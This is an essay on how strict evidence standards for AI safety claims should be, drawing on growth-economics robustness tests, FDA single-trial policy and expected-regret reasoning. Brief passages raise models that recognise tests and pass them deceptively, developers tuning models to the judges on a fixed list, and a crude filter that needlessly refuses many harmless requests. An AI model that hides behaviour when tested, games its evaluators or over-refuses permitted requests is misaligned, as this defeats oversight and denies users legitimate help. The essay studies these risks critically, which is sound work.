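Weighing gains against losses can seem too relaxed when one of the possible mistakes is a catastrophe. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs much stricter standards of evidence than other AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even under attack. They also have to establish a limit on how bad the worst case can be, because a model with an excellent average can still fail rarely and disastrously.

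Navaie therefore asks researchers to use "very conservative inference" and to examine every safety claim as though it were false. Navaie compares this with aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but doesn't propose that rate for AI because nobody has the failure records to calculate one. As in aviation, though, evidence should be stronger where failures would be more severe or harder to reverse.

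A small pilot study supports the complaint that researchers seldom check one another's safety claims. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Nine of the ten had a serious discussion of limitations, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four of those papers were about attacks or robustness. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie also coded the papers alone. The true amount of checking may be higher, since a paper can't cite replications done after it appears.

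Navaie also warns that passing a test may itself be evidence that a model is deceptive, which is only partly right. A pass can make deception more likely relative to open misbehaviour. But if failing would make it more likely that the model is dangerous, passing must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly if the model can recognise the test. Testing would be pointless under a standard that counted every result against the model.

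Navaie would require at least one independent team to try to break a major safety claim, but would not require every judge, metric and model to support it, as an all-must-hold rule would. Economists have tried something much closer to an all-must-hold rule.

### A test that almost no variable passed

By the early 1990s, economists had linked countries' growth rates to dozens of variables, from schooling to military coups. A variable that was significant in one regression often stopped being significant when the economist added another variable, and theory gave little guidance about which ones to include. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a test that Edward Leamer had developed in the 1980s, called extreme bounds analysis. It works like this:

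1. Choose a variable to test and a few standard variables to include in every regression.
2. Add up to three more variables from a large pool, and run a regression for every possible combination.
3. In each regression, find the interval that extends two standard errors on each side of the tested variable's coefficient.
4. Take the lowest and highest points that any of these intervals reaches. These are the extreme bounds.
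5. If one bound is negative and the other is positive, label the variable "not robust".

A variable fails the test if its coefficient changes sign or becomes insignificant in even one regression. Levine and Renelt found that very few variables passed, if any, and some readers concluded that they had learned nothing from the literature as a whole.

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, replied that the test may be too strong for any variable to pass, because with enough regressions the coefficient is almost bound to change sign in at least one. Sala-i-Martin ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables and looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead of its ends. For each variable, he averaged the share of each estimate's bell curve that lies on one side of zero, giving more weight to regressions that fit the data better. A variable passed if this average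 was above 95%.

| Rule | Variables that pass, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| Extreme bounds | 1 |
| More than 95% of the distribution on one side of zero, better-fitting regressions weighted more | 21 |
| The same, with all regressions weighted equally | 16 |

The extreme bounds test gave the same label, "not robust", to variables that were significant in very different shares of their regressions. A country's initial income was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions, while enrolment in higher education was significant in about 0.01% of its regressions.

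Some variables failed because of regressions that were almost uninformative. The extreme bounds for average years of primary schooling run from −3.5 to +8.0, although the weighted average of the estimates is −0.0007. The bounds for secondary, higher and total years of schooling are just as wide. Total schooling is roughly the sum of the other three, so a regression that includes all four can't separate their effects. That regression almost certainly set the bounds for all four.

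Small changes to the list could also change whether a variable passed. The number of years a country had been open to trade failed at first, with a lower bound of −0.0025. It passed when Sala-i-Martin added the investment rate to every regression, which raised the lower bound to 0.0001.

The only variable that passed the original test was the share of the population that follows Confucianism. That share is zero in most countries, and Sala-i-Martin regards it as little more than a marker for the fast-growing economies of East Asia. So the strictest test did not identify the most plausible cause of growth.

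Sala-i-Martin's method has weaknesses too. A regression can fit well for a bad reason, for example because growth affects one of the variables rather than the reverse, and such regressions could dominate the weighted average. As with the share of agreeing specifications in a multiverse analysis, a score of 95% isn't a 95% chance that the variable matters. But economists can still use the method to tell a variable that almost always holds up from one that almost never does.

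### How often a stray result sinks a sound claim

Suppose a claim about an intervention is true, and an evaluator checks it with 100 specifications, each with a 2% chance of contradicting the claim by accident. If the specifications are independent, the chance that at least one contradicts it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rule that requires the claim to hold in every specification would then reject it. With only 35 specifications, the chance of a wrongful rejection is already slightly above 50%.

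Specifications that share data are rarely independent. If 100 specifications each had a 2% chance of reversing and fell into ten independent groups whose ten members always reversed together, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If all 100 reversed together, it would be 2%. The average number of reversals is two in every case, but dependence makes them more likely to occur together.

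Tolerating a few reversals helps less when they occur together. A rule that allowed up to five would reject the true claim less than 2% of the time if the specifications were independent. With ten groups of ten that reverse together, it would reject the claim 18% of the time, because a single group's reversal would exceed the limit.

The pattern of reversals is therefore more useful than the count. Two scattered reversals out of 100 are about what chance would produce. In the invented example, the three specifications that show no reduction all use judge C, so the company can't dismiss them as chance.

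### From two drug trials to one

For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expected a company to show in two separate trials that a new drug worked. AMR.Solutions' *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) traces this rule to a 1962 law that required evidence from "investigations", in the plural. Since 1997 the law has also allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from a related disease. In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, made this the default.

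The usual significance test has a 5% error rate, half of it in the drug's favour. A useless drug therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance in both of two independent trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the same figures as 250 and 6 in 10,000.

How much the second trial helps depends on how many of the drugs that companies test don't work. The table shows a hypothetical 1,000 drugs, with trials that detect a working drug 80% of the time, and leaves out confirmatory evidence.

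| Share of drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One | 400 | 12.5 |
| 50% | Two | 320 | 0.3 |
| 5% | One | 40 | 23.8 |
| 5% | Two | 32 | 0.6 |

When half the drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs and 80 good ones. When only one in twenty works, the requirement keeps out about 23 useless drugs and 8 good ones, and more than a third of the approved drugs would be useless without it.

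Prasad and Makary argue, in effect, that drug development has moved away from the second situation. They say two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, but researchers now know much more about how a drug acts before a large trial begins. The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 also takes into account how likely a drug was to work before it was tested. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency may accept a weaker p-value than usual in some circumstances, but warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work.

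The officials also argue that a pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. If two trials share a fault, such as a poor comparison treatment, the second adds false assurance. Prasad and Makary would rather have reviewers examine one trial closely. They can still require two if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

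A single trial can give the same protection against chance as two trials if the regulator requires a one-sided p-value below 1/1,600. Europe's regulator has accepted single trials on roughly this basis since 2001. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the regulator requires evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05". However, a lower threshold doesn't protect against a fault peculiar to one trial, which a second team with different patients might expose.

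Many of the critics objected to how the officials made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked what data supported the decision and whether anyone had been consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the approach reasonable but the officials' article too short to explain it. Others had doubts about the policy itself. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the former FDA official Harpreet Singh warns that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for a common disease such as diabetes. The consultant Steven Grossman points out that companies used to have to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, and that the FDA now has to tell them when they need a second.

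The change was smaller in practice than it sounds. BioSpace cites a count that 66% of the new drugs the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that one had been the most common number of studies per approval since 2017, and worries about the strength of that evidence. The case therefore shows how regulators weigh the two kinds of mistake, but it can't yet show whether patients are better off. The change's future is also uncertain, since Makary resigned in May and the agency is on its second acting commissioner since then, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*.

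### The burden of proof

Whether it requires one trial or two, the regulator assumes that a drug doesn't work until the evidence shows that it does. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that significance tests favour the existing treatment in the same way. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better by an important amount. Statistical theory gives no reason for this imbalance. The tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake.

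Manski's example is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more, and the researchers reported observing "no benefit". The trial did not show whether the drugs worked. Manski accepts that doctors might reasonably favour standard care when it is known to work well, but no treatment for COVID-19 was known to work well in early 2020.

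Manski would judge a decision rule by its expected regret, the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes. The designers of one melanoma trial accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which is an expected regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 would be enough to keep expected regret that low, after allowing for a side effect of surgery.

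A test that favours the status quo can make people safer or less safe, depending on what the AI company is deciding. If the company will release a chatbot anyway and is deciding whether to add the extra training stage, the status quo is a chatbot without the stage, so a strict test favours less protection. If it is deciding whether the stage justifies releasing a riskier model, the status quo is no release, so the same test favours caution.

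The payoffs from those two decisions show how much strictness is worth in each. Suppose the company can require success on one test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, or on all of five independent tests like it. All five would succeed only 33% of the time if the stage worked, and almost never if it did nothing.

| Decision | Cost of wrongly saying no | Cost of wrongly saying yes | Largest expected regret, one test | Largest expected regret, five tests |
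|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the stage | 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Release, relying on the stage | 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Release, with a worse possible disaster | 5 | 500 | 25 | 3.4 |

The five-test rule is much worse for deciding whether to add the stage. For the release decision, it is better only when the loss from a wrongful release exceeds about 67 units. This comparison assumes that the tests have no systematic error, so it includes only the gains and losses from strictness that arise through chance.

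### How strict rules could backfire in AI safety

Overly strict requirements do the most direct harm by causing delay. Suppose users send the company's chatbot 10,000 harmful requests a week, and judge B's estimate of a six-point reduction is right. Then each week the company spends on further checks before adding the stage leads to about 600 more harmful answers. If the stage doesn't reduce harmful answers, the delay only saves the cost of the training and prevents some needless refusals.

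More checks also use money that could pay for better ones. Judges share many of their errors, so six extra judges might add little evidence, and the company would probably learn more by spending the money on human labels. Prasad and Makary's argument about reviewers' time also applies, since someone has to read the output of every additional check.

An all-must-hold rule also lets a critic defeat a finding by adding one inaccurate judge. Suppose the stage really halves the rate of harmful responses, from 20% to 10%. A critic insists on including judge D, which catches only 25% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With judge D, the measured rates would be about 13% and 11.5%, and a test with 1,000 responses per arm would find a significant reduction only 27% of the time. Adding this judge would therefore defeat a true claim about three times in four. To prevent this,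 the evaluator could first test each judge on two sets of responses whose rates of harmful responses are known to differ by ten points, and allow only judges that detect the difference to block the claim.

Developers can exploit strict rules as well. If a rule covers only the checks that a company reports, a careful company that reports ten judges is more likely to fail than one that reports a single judge, because it has ten chances to fail instead of one. Regulators can avoid this by setting the same list of checks for everyone, but developers may then tune their models to the judges on the list. Navaie's proposals against gaming include spot audits and independent verification of claims chosen by lottery, which are harder to prepare for.

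A company could also pass by making its product worse. Suppose it adds a crude filter that refuses any request containing a sensitive word. Judges easily recognise flat refusals, so all three report that harmful compliance fell by ten points, and the filter passes a rule that the extra stage fails. But the filter also refuses 15% of harmless requests that the chatbot used to answer, while the stage refuses only 1%. The results below assume that 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and that the stage's true effect is six points.

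| Intervention | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless requests newly refused | New refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude filter | 100 | 14,850 | 149 |
| Extra training stage | 60 | 990 | 17 |

The filter might still be right for a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon, but it would be a poor choice for most products. A company that tried many interventions and kept only those the judges unanimously supported would tend to end up with filters like this one. A combined claim that also sets a limit on needless refusals would guard against this.

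### When the harm can't be undone

The case for strict requirements is much stronger when a mistake would leave no chance to learn from it. A drug regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and the FDA officials announced their one-trial default together with a plan to collect more data after approval. Clinical Supply Leader's column describes these later data as a partial substitute for the second trial. An AI developer can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Evidence that arrives after such a release may come too late, whereas a company that wrongly delays the release can usually release the model later.

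Navaie proposes a code whose requirements vary with the type of claim. Researchers doing exploratory work need to do little more than label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and list what they don't know. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs independent replication or an outside attempt to break it. A claim used to justify deployment has to meet all eight of the code's principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

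These tiers govern claims, so they need not delay a safeguard that a developer adds but does not rely on. Under Navaie's code, a developer would need outside verification before claiming that a new monitor reduces catastrophic misuse. But the developer could switch the monitor on while waiting, provided the monitor is unlikely to do harm.

Stricter requirements also have to reduce the danger. Suppose a model gives no catastrophic answers to 1,000 independent test requests. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for requests of that kind is about 0.3%. Having ten perfect judges confirm that there were no failures wouldn't lower that limit, because there would still be only 1,000 responses. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests without a failure, and an attacker could still try something the evaluator hadn't thought of. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can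 rule out every failure of a general-purpose system. Where the harm would be irreversible, extra effort should therefore go into independent attempts to break the safeguard, and into other protections in case it fails, before more judges for the same responses.
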